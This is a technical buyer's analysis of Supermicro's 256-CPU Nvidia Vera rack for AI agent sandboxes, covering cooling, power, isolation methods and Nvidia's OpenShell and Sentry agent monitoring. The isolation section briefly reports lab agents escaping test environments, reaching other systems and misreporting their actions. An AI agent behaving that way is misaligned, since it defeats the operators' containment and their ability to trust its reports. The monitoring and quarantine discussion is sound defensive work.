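According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia puts up to eight CPUs in a tray one rack unit high. The rack therefore needs 32 trays, which leaves 16 of its 48 units for power equipment, switches and other hardware. At the highest setting, the CPUs in one tray produce 3.6 kW of heat in a space less than 4.5 centimeters high.

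The flow needed to carry heat away depends on how much heat the fluid can hold and how much warmer the operator lets it become:

Mass flow = heat / (specific heat × temperature rise)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by 1 °C. The "PG25" in the name of Supermicro's PG25-A coolant usually means water mixed with 25% propylene glycol, which has a specific heat of about 3.9 kJ. To remove 115.2 kW with a rise of 10 °C, the rack needs 115.2 / (3.9 × 10) = 2.95 kg of coolant per second, or about 174 liters a minute. Each tray gets a little over 5 liters a minute. Supermicro doesn't publish the specific heat of its mixture, but even plain water would need only about 5% less flow.

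Air holds far less heat than the same volume of liquid. Removing the same heat with the same temperature rise would take about 570,000 liters of air a minute, more than 3,000 times the volume. Even if the front of each tray were completely open, the air would have to pass through it at about 15 meters per second, or 54 km/h. Letting the air warm by 20 degrees would halve the speed, but the components in real trays obstruct the airflow. Supermicro also sells air-cooled Vera servers, with fewer CPUs in the same space.

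At the planning figure of 142 kW, the coolant flow rises to about 214 liters a minute. Operators can pump less if they accept hotter coolant. Halving the flow doubles the coolant's temperature rise, and each degree added to the coolant makes the chips about a degree hotter. More flow keeps the chips cooler but uses more electricity, because pump power grows roughly with the cube of the flow through the same pipes.

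### From cold plates to cooling towers

Supermicro's DLC-2 system removes heat through two loops of liquid. In the loop that passes through the servers, coolant enters a tray, flows through cold plates pressed against the chips and leaves warmer. Manifolds, vertical pipes with a connection for each tray, deliver the cool liquid to the trays and collect it after it has warmed. In March, Supermicro (2026) described a GPU server for the same MGX rack family that connects to the manifold and the power supply as it slides into place. If the CPU trays work the same way, a technician can replace one without draining the rack.

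The warm coolant then goes to a CDU, where it passes its heat through thin metal walls to the building's water. The two liquids never mix, which protects the narrow channels in the cold plates from dirt and minerals in the building's water and limits how much liquid can escape if a hose in a rack fails. Supermicro advertises the high electrical resistance of PG25-A, which should reduce the risk of a short circuit after a leak. Resistance can fall as a coolant picks up impurities, so this benefit depends on maintenance.

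The building's water carries the heat outdoors, usually to a cooling tower, which cools the water by letting some of it evaporate. If evaporation removed all the heat from a 142 kW rack, about 5,000 liters of water would evaporate each day. Towers also drain some water regularly to keep minerals from building up.

Warm coolant makes this last step cheaper. Nvidia designed the NVL72 rack for liquid at 45 °C. A CDU can't cool the server loop all the way to the temperature of the building's water, and engineers call the remaining difference the approach temperature. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a CDU that transfers 1,800 kW with an approach of 4 °C. If the 45 °C figure refers to coolant entering the rack, such a CDU needs building water at 41 °C or below. Outdoor air can cool water to that temperature almost anywhere for most of the year, without the electric chillers that colder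 water would require.

Nobody seems to have published the temperature limit for the 256-CPU rack. The shared MGX design makes 45 °C plausible, but a buyer should get the limit in writing, along with the chips' full-load speed at that temperature.

Supermicro promises a "dramatically lower PUE" in its summer description of the rack. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so the ideal is 1.0. Supermicro doesn't give a PUE for the rack or name a baseline. StorageReview's *Supermicro Expands Liquid Cooling for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* likewise mentions energy and water savings from warm-water cooling without giving amounts. The saving will be large for a site that now chills its air and small for one that already uses warm water.

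### Why the room still needs air cooling

Supermicro calls the rack "100% liquid-cooled", but its optional layout for combining CPU racks with NVL72 racks includes rear-door heat exchangers and hot-aisle containment, according to Hartware. A rear-door heat exchanger is a radiator in a rack's back door that cools air as it leaves the rack. Hot-aisle containment encloses the aisle behind the racks to keep hot air from mixing with the cool air in the rest of the room.

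The percentage describes how the equipment inside the rack is cooled, but some heat still escapes into the room because pipes and metal surfaces at 45 °C or more warm the air around them. Supermicro describes DLC-2 as engineered for "near total heat capture". If 3% of the heat escaped, a 142 kW rack would release about 4 kW into the room, as much as two or three electric heaters. A row of 16 such racks would release 68 kW, which the room's air conditioning would have to remove.

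Networking and storage equipment adds to this, because some switches and storage servers still rely on fans. In its June blueprint for NVL72 sites, Supermicro (2026) places six networking racks and six storage racks beside every 16 compute racks. Supermicro recommends the rear doors as a supplement for warmer rooms, so a customer with a cool room and few air-cooled machines may not need them.

### Sharing coolant distribution units

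Supermicro's largest CDUs can each transfer up to 1.8 MW of heat. *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (ServerNews, 2026) reported in September that the company was shipping NVL72 racks with one of them. At full capacity, one unit could serve 15 racks at 115 kW of CPU heat each, or 12 racks at 142 kW each.

GIGABYTE's 1,800 kW rating applies at an approach temperature of 4 °C. A CDU transfers less heat when warm building water narrows the temperature gap between that water and the coolant. Supermicro doesn't state the approach temperature for its own rating, so a buyer can't tell whether one unit could safely cool 12 racks on a hot afternoon.

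A site with only one CDU would lose every rack connected to it when the unit failed or needed repair. With 12 racks, that is about 270,000 cores. The usual remedy is to install one more unit than the heat requires, so 12 racks need two CDUs instead of one, and 36 racks need four instead of three. Large sites therefore pay proportionally less for the spare. StorageReview's *Supermicro Adds NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL4 DCBBS Blueprint* describes a design with three CDUs for eight racks of up to 362 kW each. If those are also 1.8 MW units, any two of them could handle the full 2.9 MW heat load.

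Two CDUs that share one electrical feed or one building water pipe can fail together, so a spare unit doesn't protect against every fault. GIGABYTE's model has two separate power feeds and two pumps, either of which is sufficient on its own. The building's water supply needs similar backup.

A 1.8 MW unit has more than 12 times the capacity a single CPU rack needs. In June, Supermicro said it was still developing smaller CDUs that fit inside a 52-unit rack. It also planned liquid-to-air coolers, which pass the coolant's heat to the air in the room, for sites without a building water loop. The 200 kW version has enough capacity for one CPU rack and the 500 kW version for three, but Supermicro has announced these coolers for NVL72 racks, so a buyer would need to confirm that they work with the CPU rack. The building's air conditioning would also have to remove all 142 kW of heat from each rack,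 which few ordinary server rooms could do.

### Adding CPU racks to an NVL72 site

GIGABYTE lists its version of the NVL72 at up to 240 kW. Supermicro pairs one NVL72 with its 200 kW liquid-to-air cooler, which suggests the NVL72 can also run at somewhat less power. A CPU rack at its highest setting produces about 60% as much heat as an NVL72 at GIGABYTE's maximum. At a site with a fixed power supply, each CPU rack uses power that could otherwise run about 43 GPUs in an NVL72.

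The agents' workload determines how much of a site's power goes to CPU racks. In the earlier example of coding agents, one CPU rack served four NVL72 racks and added about 15% to their power draw. The retrieval agents needed 1.4 CPU racks for every NVL72 rack, which would add 83%. An operator who used the coding ratio for a retrieval service would run short of both cores and power.

The smallest unit in Supermicro's blueprint has 16 NVL72 racks, four 1.8 MW CDUs and cooling towers that can handle 5 MW. At 240 kW each, the NVL72 racks produce 3.84 MW of heat. Adding four CPU racks for coding agents raises the total to 4.4 MW, which three CDUs could still handle if the fourth failed. Retrieval agents would need 23 CPU racks, bringing the total to 7.1 MW. That would require all four CDUs, leaving no spare, and is well above the towers' capacity.

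The two kinds of rack may also share many parts. Nvidia says its 192-CPU rack for scientific computing reuses the NVL72's chassis, power distribution and cooling parts. It hasn't said this as explicitly about the 256-CPU rack, though both use the MGX design. Shared parts would let an operator keep one stock of spares and switch a rack position from GPUs to CPUs later, if its cables, pipes and power limits suit both racks.

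### Alternating current or 800 volts of direct current

The rack can run on conventional alternating current (AC) or on 800-volt direct current (DC) from a neighboring rack. The two options differ mainly in where AC is converted to DC and where the backup batteries are.

With an AC feed, a data center usually protects its servers with a central uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A common type converts incoming AC to DC, which also keeps its batteries charged, and then back to AC. Power shelves in the server rack convert it to DC again. Each conversion loses some energy as heat. In the 800-volt option, battery backup units in the neighboring rack store and deliver DC, so the power doesn't have to pass through a central UPS.

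Higher voltage also reduces the current, since current equals power divided by voltage. Many AI racks distribute power internally at about 50 volts. Servers using 135 kW draw 2,700 amperes at that voltage, compared with 169 at 800 volts. The energy lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the same cable would lose 256 times as much at 50 volts as at 800. Nvidia's NVL72 design has a liquid-cooled busbar, the metal bar that carries power to the trays, probably because its current is so high. Supermicro doesn't say where its 800-volt option steps the voltage down for the CPU trays, so it is unclear how much of the rack's internal wiring benefits.

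According to the October release, as published by Hartware, the DC option lowers costs, frees floor space and can make power conversion more efficient. The release again gives no figures.

A rough calculation suggests that avoiding a central UPS saves a useful amount of electricity, but that this saving alone is unlikely to decide whether to do without one. If the UPS loses 4% of the power for a 142 kW rack, avoiding it saves 5.7 kW, or about 50,000 kWh over a year at full load. At 10 cents per kWh, that is $5,000, plus a little for the cooling needed to remove the UPS's waste heat. A new site could save more by not having to buy a central UPS. A site that already has a suitable one would be paying for a second set of batteries.

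Most of the floor space saved is in the room that would have held the UPS, but the power rack takes up a position in the server hall, where space near the cooling pipes is often scarcer. The saving depends heavily on how many CPU racks one power rack can feed, which Supermicro hasn't said.

The DC option requires more of the building's staff because direct current can sustain an arc when a switch opens. Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps the switch break the circuit. Breakers, connectors and work procedures must therefore be suitable for 800 volts DC. Local rules may also restrict large batteries in a server hall. The technology is still new in AI racks. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab* covered a demonstration of it at Nvidia in July 2026.

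### Backup power for the pumps

Batteries in the power rack keep the CPUs running during an outage, but the coolant pumps need backup power too. GIGABYTE's CDU, for example, runs on 380-volt AC. If an operator removed the central UPS without providing other backup power for the CDUs, an outage would stop the coolant flow while the servers kept producing heat.

If the coolant pumps stopped, the CPUs would overheat quickly. If the rack holds 20 liters of coolant, 115 kW of heat would warm the still liquid by about 1.4 °C per second, or 10 °C in seven seconds. The CPUs would have to slow down or shut off long before a typical backup generator was ready. The pumps therefore need uninterrupted power, for example from their own small UPS.

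Supermicro doesn't say how long its battery units can power the rack. A 142 kW rack uses 2.4 kWh in one minute and 12 kWh in five. One minute may be enough at a site with reliable generators. Without generators, the batteries only have to last until the operator has saved the sandboxes' work and shut down the servers. The operator should measure how long that takes with a full rack.

Buyers who choose the AC feed should ask how many power shelves the rack has. Each NVL72 in Supermicro's blueprint has four 110 kW shelves. If the CPU rack used the same shelves, two could easily supply the servers' 135 kW, but one could not. If one of the two failed, the rack would have to limit its CPUs to about 350 watts each or shut some down. A third shelf would avoid this.

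### Preparing the site

Supermicro's survey team checks the loading dock, the hall's dimensions, the floor's load rating, and the existing power and cooling. A mistake can delay a rack for months, so it makes sense to complete the survey before signing for a delivery date.

Supermicro hasn't published the weight of the CPU rack. If it weighed 1,500 kg when full and measured 0.6 by 1.2 meters at the base, it would load the floor with about 2,100 kg per square meter. Many older raised floors can't carry that without reinforcement. The rack arrives assembled, so the floors and elevators along the route from the loading dock must also be able to accommodate it.

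A buyer should check the temperature, flow and quality of the building's water. The temperature figure should come from the hottest days on record, because a winter test won't show whether the cooling towers can keep the water cool enough in summer. Water that is too cold is also a problem, since moisture from the room's air condenses on any pipe below the dew point and may drip onto the electronics. GIGABYTE requires the water's quality to meet the guidelines of ASHRAE, an engineering society that sets standards for heating and cooling. Supermicro presumably has similar limits, and a buyer should find out whether breaching them would void the warranty.

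Leak detection has to cover both the rack and the pipes leading to it. Lenovo's *Rack front view* shows a drip pan at the bottom of an earlier NVL72 rack. A pan is most useful with a sensor in it that alerts staff or closes valves automatically. Automatic shutoff needs care, because a false alarm that stops the coolant would also stop the rack's 22,528 cores.

The final test should take place on site after installation. Supermicro's factory tests can show that the servers work, but they can't cover the customer's pipes, pumps and power feeds. An operator can run every CPU at full load for several hours, then switch off one coolant distribution unit and one power feed in turn. The chips should keep their normal speed throughout.

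### Recognizing cooling failures

Most cooling faults show up first as a change in temperature, flow or pressure. GIGABYTE sells a management kit that monitors CDUs and rear doors across a cluster, and Supermicro says its software collects sensor data from every CDU. Single readings are hard to interpret because coolant temperature rises with server load. It is more useful to compare readings between trays, or with readings taken at the same load a month earlier.

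| Fault | Signs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Lost flow | All trays heat up within seconds, and the gap between incoming and outgoing coolant widens | Pumps, valves, the CDU's power supply |
| Blocked tray | One tray's chips run hotter than others under the same load, while readings for the whole rack look normal | Connectors, cold plates, trapped air |
| Fouled CDU | The approach temperature grows over weeks or months at the same load and flow | Filters, heat exchanger, water quality |
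| Leak | Pressure or coolant level keeps falling, or a sensor detects liquid | Hoses, connectors, drip pan |
| Warm building water | Coolant enters every rack too hot, although its flow is normal | Cooling towers, building pumps |

Fouling is a gradual buildup of minerals, corrosion or bacteria on surfaces that should carry heat. Glycol helps keep bacteria from growing, so staff who top up the server loop with plain water can cause fouling by diluting the glycol. Frequent top-ups may also be the only sign of a slow leak.

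The chips throttle, or lower their clock frequency, to avoid overheating. Operators can easily miss throttling on a single tray. A tray has 704 of the rack's 22,528 cores, so if all its CPUs fell to half speed, the rack's total output would drop by less than 2%. But tool calls on that tray would take up to twice as long, and a training run that waits for its slowest attempt could slow down by far more than 2%. Operators can catch throttling by logging each CPU's frequency and temperature alongside the duration of its jobs.

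## Isolating and monitoring the sandboxes

An operator also has to decide how firmly to separate the programs that share a server. Nobody reviews an agent's code before it runs. The code may be faulty, or the agent may have followed a harmful instruction on a web page. At the advertised density, a server with two CPUs holds 176 sandboxes, each of which may belong to a different customer.

Nvidia (2026) argued for stronger separation when it introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform in September. It cited recent reports from several AI laboratories that their agents had escaped test environments and reached other systems. Some of these agents also misreported what they had done, so an operator can't rely on an agent's account of its work.

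In training, the sandboxes usually all belong to one developer, so there are no other customers to protect. The developer still has to keep agents from copying answers from other attempts.

### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

A container is a group of programs with its own view of the server's files, processes and network. All the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. Sharing a kernel keeps containers lightweight, but a flaw in it can expose every sandbox on the server.

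Operators can reduce this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between each container and the server's own kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, open-source software from Google. When a sandboxed program tries to open a file, gVisor handles the request itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the server's kernel. Each request takes longer as a result. This barely slows a long calculation, which makes few requests, but it has more effect on compiling a project or installing a package, which can involve thousands of small files.

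A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives each sandbox its own kernel and uses the CPU's hardware to isolate its memory. This is usually the strongest separation of the three. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source microVM software, is specified to start a machine within 125 milliseconds and use at most 5 MiB of memory to manage it, not counting the memory that the sandbox's own kernel needs. Unikraft's *The Ten-Millisecond Agent* (2026) reports that a full agent environment starts in about 10 milliseconds on the company's own microVM platform.

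| Method | What separates the sandboxes | Start-up time | Extra memory per sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The server's shared kernel | Usually under a second | Almost none |
| Container with a user-space kernel | A second kernel that runs as a program | Up to 200 ms for 90% of sandboxes in Google's service, which starts some in advance | Typically tens of MB |
| MicroVM | CPU hardware and a kernel for each sandbox | Up to 125 ms for Firecracker, about 10 ms for Unikraft | Up to 5 MiB for Firecracker, plus the sandbox's kernel |

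These figures come from different machines, none of them Vera, but they are precise enough to show that start-up time is rarely a reason to avoid microVMs on this rack. In the earlier example of five-minute sandboxes, the rack needs 75 starts a second, or one about every 1.7 seconds on each of its 128 servers. Faster start-up matters more when a training round starts all the sandboxes at once. If a server started its 176 microVMs one after another, it would need 22 seconds at 125 milliseconds each, but under 2 seconds at 10 milliseconds each.

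Memory overhead matters only when sandboxes are small. If each microVM adds 100 MB of overhead, 22,500 of them add 2.25 TB, about 1% of the recommended memory. For the live service with 2 GB sandboxes, the same overhead reduces the number that fit in memory from 100,000 to about 95,000. But at Daytona's density of 2,000 sandboxes per CPU, the overhead would take up a quarter of each sandbox's 390 MB. Each microVM also keeps its own copy in memory of the files it reads, while containers on the same server can share one copy.

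Unikraft claims that one server can hold hundreds of thousands of agents in microVMs, compared with a few hundred on systems that keep every machine running. The larger number includes sleeping agents that use no CPU or memory, so it isn't comparable to the rack's 22,500 running sandboxes.

A service that runs code for many customers has good reason to accept the overhead of microVMs, or at least of a user-space kernel. A developer training its own model can often use containers, as long as the server holds nothing else of value.

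*How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a test by CoreWeave, a cloud company, in which sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 CPU and agents completed their loops 1.8 times as fast. Nvidia's summary of the results also mentions a single rack with over 11,000 concurrent agent environments, about half of Supermicro's figure. That would be consistent with two cores per sandbox on a 256-CPU rack or one core per sandbox on a 128-CPU rack. To interpret either figure, a buyer needs to know what resources each sandbox gets.

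### The rack's network cards

Nvidia's product page lists 64 network slots that support BlueField-4 cards, two for each of the rack's 32 trays. That is one slot for every 352 sandboxes at the advertised density. 3DTested's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88 core Vera CPUs* gives 74 cards, but 64 is more likely to be right because 74 doesn't divide evenly among 32 trays.

Nvidia says in a security post that it embeds BlueField-4 in Vera CPU trays, but Supermicro hasn't said how many of the cards it installs, and a slot that supports one may be empty or hold a different card.

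The purchase order should state how many BlueField-4 cards the rack has and which servers each one connects. If the rack has 128 servers with two CPUs each, it has half as many cards as servers. Two servers may share a card, or half the servers may use another kind of card. Nvidia's monitoring software runs on BlueField-4 and can inspect a server's traffic only if it passes through the card.

Neither company gives the speed of the cards in this rack. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* and F5's *Secure-by-design storage for agentic AI* both cite up to 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for enforcing network rules in Nvidia's storage platform, which uses BlueField-4. A full-width sixth-generation PCIe slot carries roughly 1,000 Gb/s in each direction, enough for a card that fast, but a fifth-generation slot carries only about 500. The product page doesn't give the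 PCIe generation, but the sixth is likely because Vera supports it.

### Bandwidth when every sandbox is active

If every sandbox on a card sends or receives data at the same time, each one's share is:

Bandwidth per sandbox = card speed / sandboxes per card

Dividing 800 Gb/s evenly among 352 sandboxes gives each one 2.27 Gb/s, or 284 MB per second. The table also shows the live service with 100,000 sandboxes and a card at half that speed.

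| Sandboxes in the rack | Sandboxes per card | Share at 800 Gb/s | Share at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,528 | 352 | 284 MB/s | 142 MB/s |
| 100,000 | about 1,563 | 64 MB/s | 32 MB/s |

These are upper limits for traffic that leaves the server, and they assume that all 64 cards are present and the switches can carry their combined 51.2 terabits per second. Even the smallest share is more than enough for an agent that exchanges text with a model. A sandbox would need 3.5 seconds to load a 1 GB data set at the highest share and 31 seconds at the lowest.

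Saving and restoring idle agents is more demanding. Doing this once a minute for each of the 100,000 agents in the earlier example, with 2 GB per agent, would use about half the cards' total capacity in each direction.

The site's internet connection will usually limit downloads long before the network cards do. If 22,528 sandboxes shared a 100 Gb/s connection, each would get 4.4 megabits per second, and a 50 MB software package would take a minute and a half to download. A local copy of popular packages would avoid most of that wait and cost far less than faster network cards.

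### What Spectrum-X Ethernet adds

Spectrum-X is Nvidia's combination of Ethernet switches and network cards for AI data centers. According to ServeTheHome, it carries the traffic between the rack's trays, because Vera's NVLink connection reaches only adjacent chips. In ordinary Ethernet, several large transfers may take the same path while others are nearly empty. Spectrum-X spreads traffic across the available paths and slows senders before a switch overflows.

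Nvidia promises high effective bandwidth, low latency and "performance isolation", meaning that one customer's burst of traffic should not slow another's. Isolation probably matters most to a rack of sandboxes. GPUs in a training run exchange data in step, so one delayed transfer can hold up all of them, but sandboxes rarely depend on each other this way. Spectrum-X also can't raise a sandbox's share above the limits in the table.

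Keeping customers from reaching each other's data depends on network rules and on who can change them, not on performance isolation. In its NVL72 racks, Nvidia routes all network settings through the BlueField-4 card's own processor, so a customer who controls an entire server can't change them. A buyer who plans to rent out whole servers should check that the CPU rack works the same way.

### OpenShell's limits on each agent

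Isolation separates each sandbox from the others, but an agent still needs some access to files, databases and websites. OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source software for running agents, controls that access. According to Hartware's text of the October release, OpenShell runs on the rack's Vera CPUs and follows the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires.

The operator writes these permissions in a policy file. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, the policy covers files, network connections, credentials and requests to the kernel, and OpenShell logs every decision to allow or deny an action. Nvidia divides the software into four parts:

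- The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies.
- The sandbox isolates the agent's programs and restricts their access to files and processes.
- The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, checks outgoing requests against the policy and controls the use of credentials.
- The policy prover checks mathematically that a policy stays within a ceiling set by the organization.

Suppose a support agent needs to look up an order. It sends a database query without a password, because agents never receive real credentials. The supervisor checks whether the policy allows this agent to use this database. If so, it supplies the password and forwards the query. If a developer later gives the agent permission to change orders, but the organization's ceiling on permissions allows only reading, the prover finds the conflict, though it can't determine whether the ceiling is sensible.

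In *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, Barkley (2026) calls these controls deterministic, meaning the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. This makes OpenShell easier to test than a safeguard that relies on a model's judgment. But a permitted action can still be a mistake. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds can refund the wrong customer.

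OpenShell alone is no reason to choose this rack. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Linux, Kubernetes, Windows and the major cloud platforms among the systems that Nvidia's design supports. Unikraft can also keep credentials away from agents by using a separate microVM to add them to outgoing requests.

### OpenShell's move to a foundation

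On November 10, 2026, Nvidia donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The code was already open source, so the donation mainly changed who governs the project. Barkley says the organizations that build OpenShell into their products will now govern it. That lowers the risk for a buyer who doesn't want to depend on Nvidia for security software, although the announcement doesn't cover Sentry, the program that runs on the network card.

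OpenShell joined the foundation at its entry level, confusingly called Sandbox, which is for experimental projects that few organizations have tested widely in production (CNCF, 2026). The software is changing quickly. The October 27 version prevented gateways from starting without authentication, and a version released a week later changed the log format, which can break existing monitoring tools. Operators should test each update before installing it across a rack.

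Nvidia portrays OpenShell as more mature. Barkley says hundreds of organizations have used it, and on December 1 Nvidia named CrowdStrike, Databricks, IBM, Palantir and Perplexity among the adopters. Adoption by security companies is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many agents they run under OpenShell or how well its limits have held.

### Sentry on the network card

Sentry gives the operator a second check that doesn't depend on the server's own software. Nvidia (2026) explains in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* that the BlueField-4 card sits on the server's only path to the model. An agent therefore has to go through the card to get its next instruction from the model.

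There, a program called DOCA Tower decrypts the request and compares it with the operator's rules. A second program, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory from the card to identify what is running in the sandbox. Sentry combines the two kinds of information, so a rule might, for instance, allow a request only if it comes from a container whose digital fingerprint matches an approved version. Sentry can also use AI models to look for unusual behavior. They can check a request before it goes through, which delays it but allows Sentry to stop it, or in parallel, which adds no delay but may detect a problem too late to stop the request.

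If an agent breaks the rules, Sentry can quarantine it by cutting off its traffic. The agent then can't reach the model to choose another action, but a program it has already started may keep running on the CPU until it finishes or the operator's software ends it. A quarantine should therefore also trigger the removal of the sandbox.

The card keeps records designed to reveal tampering with them, which helps investigators reconstruct what an agent did. Because DOCA Tower decrypts the traffic, these records may contain customers' prompts and data, so the operator has to protect them. Vera also supports confidential computing, which normally encrypts a sandbox's memory so that nothing outside the sandbox can read it. A buyer who wants both confidential computing and DOCA Argus should ask whether they work on the same sandbox.

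### Why the monitor uses no host CPU time

Nvidia says each BlueField-4 card combines a 64-core version of its Grace CPU with a network chip. Sentry runs on those cores and has its own access to the traffic and the server's memory, so the Vera cores don't have to stop work to run it. Reading memory from the card uses a little of the server's memory bandwidth. The monitoring also uses electricity, and the buyer has to pay for the card.

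Hartware goes further and writes, in translation, that OpenShell and Sentry together work "without using host CPU resources". This can apply only to Sentry, because OpenShell runs on the Vera CPUs. Operators should measure how much CPU time OpenShell uses, especially for agents that make many short tool calls.

According to Pogorelec, Nvidia also says that Sentry on BlueField-4 can increase agent capacity by up to 20%. Moving work from the CPUs to the cards can raise capacity that much only if the work was taking one sixth of the CPUs' time, since 1 / (1 − 1/6) = 1.2. An operator whose monitoring now takes 2% of CPU time would gain about 2%, and one that does no monitoring would gain nothing. The 64 cards have 4,096 cores, or 18% as many as the Vera CPUs, so a gain near 20% is possible, but probably only if the servers were already running heavy security software.

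### The evidence for quarantine within milliseconds

Nobody outside Nvidia appears to have published a test of the quarantine claim. Supermicro's release repeats it, and Pogorelec attributes it to Nvidia. CoreWeave has published results on speed but not on containment. GamesBeat also reports Nvidia's claim that its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times as fast as existing rival products that need no software on the monitored machine, but gives no time in milliseconds.

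The claim is plausible for simple rules, because a network card can block a connection almost immediately once told to. Deciding that an agent has misbehaved may take much longer, particularly if an AI model has to read the traffic first. Nvidia's figure is therefore useful only if it is clear when the timing starts. At the full-load share of 284 MB per second, a sandbox could send 2.8 MB in ten milliseconds, so for sensitive data it is safer to block a forbidden request than to quarantine the agent afterwards.

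False alarms could be a more frequent problem than slow quarantines. At 75 new sandboxes a second, the rack starts about 6.5 million a day. If Sentry wrongly quarantined one in 100,000, the work in about 65 sandboxes would be lost each day. Training software should record these cases separately, as it should with attempts that end because a server runs out of memory.

A buyer can test this with a scripted agent that sends a harmless request to a forbidden test address. The receiving machine shows whether anything arrived, and synchronized clocks show how long the block and the quarantine took. The buyer should repeat the test with every sandbox active, count how many permitted requests Sentry stops, and restart a card to see whether its servers lose their connection or keep running without a monitor.

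## Choosing between this rack, other servers and rented capacity

Most of the agent work this rack handles can also run on other servers or in a rented sandbox. The choice therefore depends mainly on how steadily an operator would use the rack's 22,528 cores and whether the operator's software runs on Arm.

### Intended buyers

Supermicro's main target is operators of large GPU clusters. According to Hartware, the company argues that AI factories with hundreds or thousands of GPUs need dedicated CPUs for their agents' sandboxes. Nvidia similarly recommends its CPU rack as a separate tier for teams that have treated sandboxes as an afterthought on their GPU servers. A separate rack makes sense once sandboxes and GPU management compete for the same cores, but a small cluster may not fill it. In the earlier coding-agent example, one NVL72 needed only 23% of a CPU rack.

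Labs doing reinforcement learning are probably the best match for this rack, because their sandboxes can keep a core busy for hours, which is the assumption behind the figure of 22,500. These labs also account for much of the current demand. Dina (2026), in *‘There will be a CPU crunch’*, reports that Daytona earns about 70% of its revenue from post-training, the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning.

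Sandbox providers such as Daytona and Modal make money by fitting many customers onto each server. Killian (2026) notes in *Modal Claims NVIDIA Vera CPUs Offer 2X Throughput Over Intel And AMD* that one customer's burst of CPU use must not slow another's work. Fast cores help because each burst ends sooner. But providers must also run whatever software customers bring, and some of it needs x86.

Some of the uses Supermicro proposes without GPUs suit the rack better than others. Large software builds can compile many files in parallel, and databases can use the memory bandwidth if they spread their work across servers. Cluster management is hardly a reason to buy 256 CPUs, because Slurm and Kubernetes usually need only a few servers for their control software. The 192-CPU rack is the more obvious choice for simulations that don't yet run on GPUs.

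### Known users of Vera

The companies known to use Vera overlap with these groups. Nvidia reports that its executive Ian Buck hand-delivered the first systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle's cloud division and SpaceXAI, which suggests there were only a few early machines. After the March launch, heise online also listed Meta, Alibaba, Cloudflare and Nebius among the companies planning to use the chip.

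On October 1, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that CoreWeave was adding Vera for the CPU work around agents. On October 28, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reported that Oracle had made Vera generally available without attached GPUs. Oracle's release is the strongest evidence so far of demand for Vera as a separate CPU, because it is offered to ordinary customers.

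Others are at an earlier stage. Coutand says Perplexity plans to use Vera in a future production system. Burke says Prime Intellect, which trains models and rents out computing power, tested Vera and found 30% higher sandbox throughput per CPU than on x86, but the test doesn't mean the company has placed an order.

None of these reports mentions a company buying the 256-CPU rack from Supermicro, which is unsurprising because the product has been on sale for only six weeks. A buyer therefore has no named owner to call yet about how the rack runs under load, and should ask Supermicro for a reference customer before signing.

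### Core density against x86 racks

Nvidia and its partners present the rack as unusually dense, but heise online points out that AMD and Intel racks can hold more cores. Its example uses Supermicro's own "Twin" servers, which fit two separate servers into each rack unit. Each server has two CPUs, so 40 units hold:

40 units × 2 servers × 2 CPUs = 160 CPUs

With 160 of AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 CPUs, the total is 30,720 cores, 36% more than in the Vera rack. The count is realistic, since Supermicro has announced liquid-cooled servers of this kind for two CPUs of up to 500 watts each. heise online gives the total CPU power as 75 kW, but 160 CPUs at 500 watts would draw 80 kW.

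| Rack | CPUs | Cores | Maximum CPU power | Watts per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 256 | 22,528 | 115 kW | 5.1 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 160 | 30,720 | 80 kW | 2.6 |
| Intel Xeon 6780E | 160 | 23,040 | 53 kW | 2.3 |
| Intel Xeon 6 with 288 cores | 160 | 46,080 | Up to 80 kW | Up to 1.7 |

The last row is less useful to most buyers because Intel offers that chip only to preferred customers. Both Intel chips also use a smaller type of core that runs only one thread.

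A rack unit of Twin servers holds four EPYC chips with 768 cores in total, while a unit of Vera trays holds eight CPUs with 704. AMD's lead per unit is therefore only 9%. The rest of the gap arises because the Vera trays fill 32 units, compared with 40 for the Twin servers in heise online's count.

Nvidia promotes Vera for its speed per thread rather than its core count, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage*. To match the total output of 30,720 EPYC cores, each Vera core has to do 1.36 times as much work as an EPYC core. On the SPEC integer programs, it did 1.5 times as much as a core in AMD's 128-core chip. Cores in the 192-core chip are probably slower, because more of them share a similar power budget. The Vera rack therefore probably does at least as much work as the AMD rack, with fewer cores.

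Vera's advantage in memory bandwidth is larger. Nvidia says one Vera has up to twice the peak bandwidth of a traditional CPU. If each x86 chip had half of Vera's 1.2 TB/s, 160 of them would have 96 TB/s together, compared with about 300 TB/s for the Vera rack. The Vera rack would then have more than four times as much bandwidth per core. That matters for analytics, but the desktop study suggested it may matter little for a typical coding agent.

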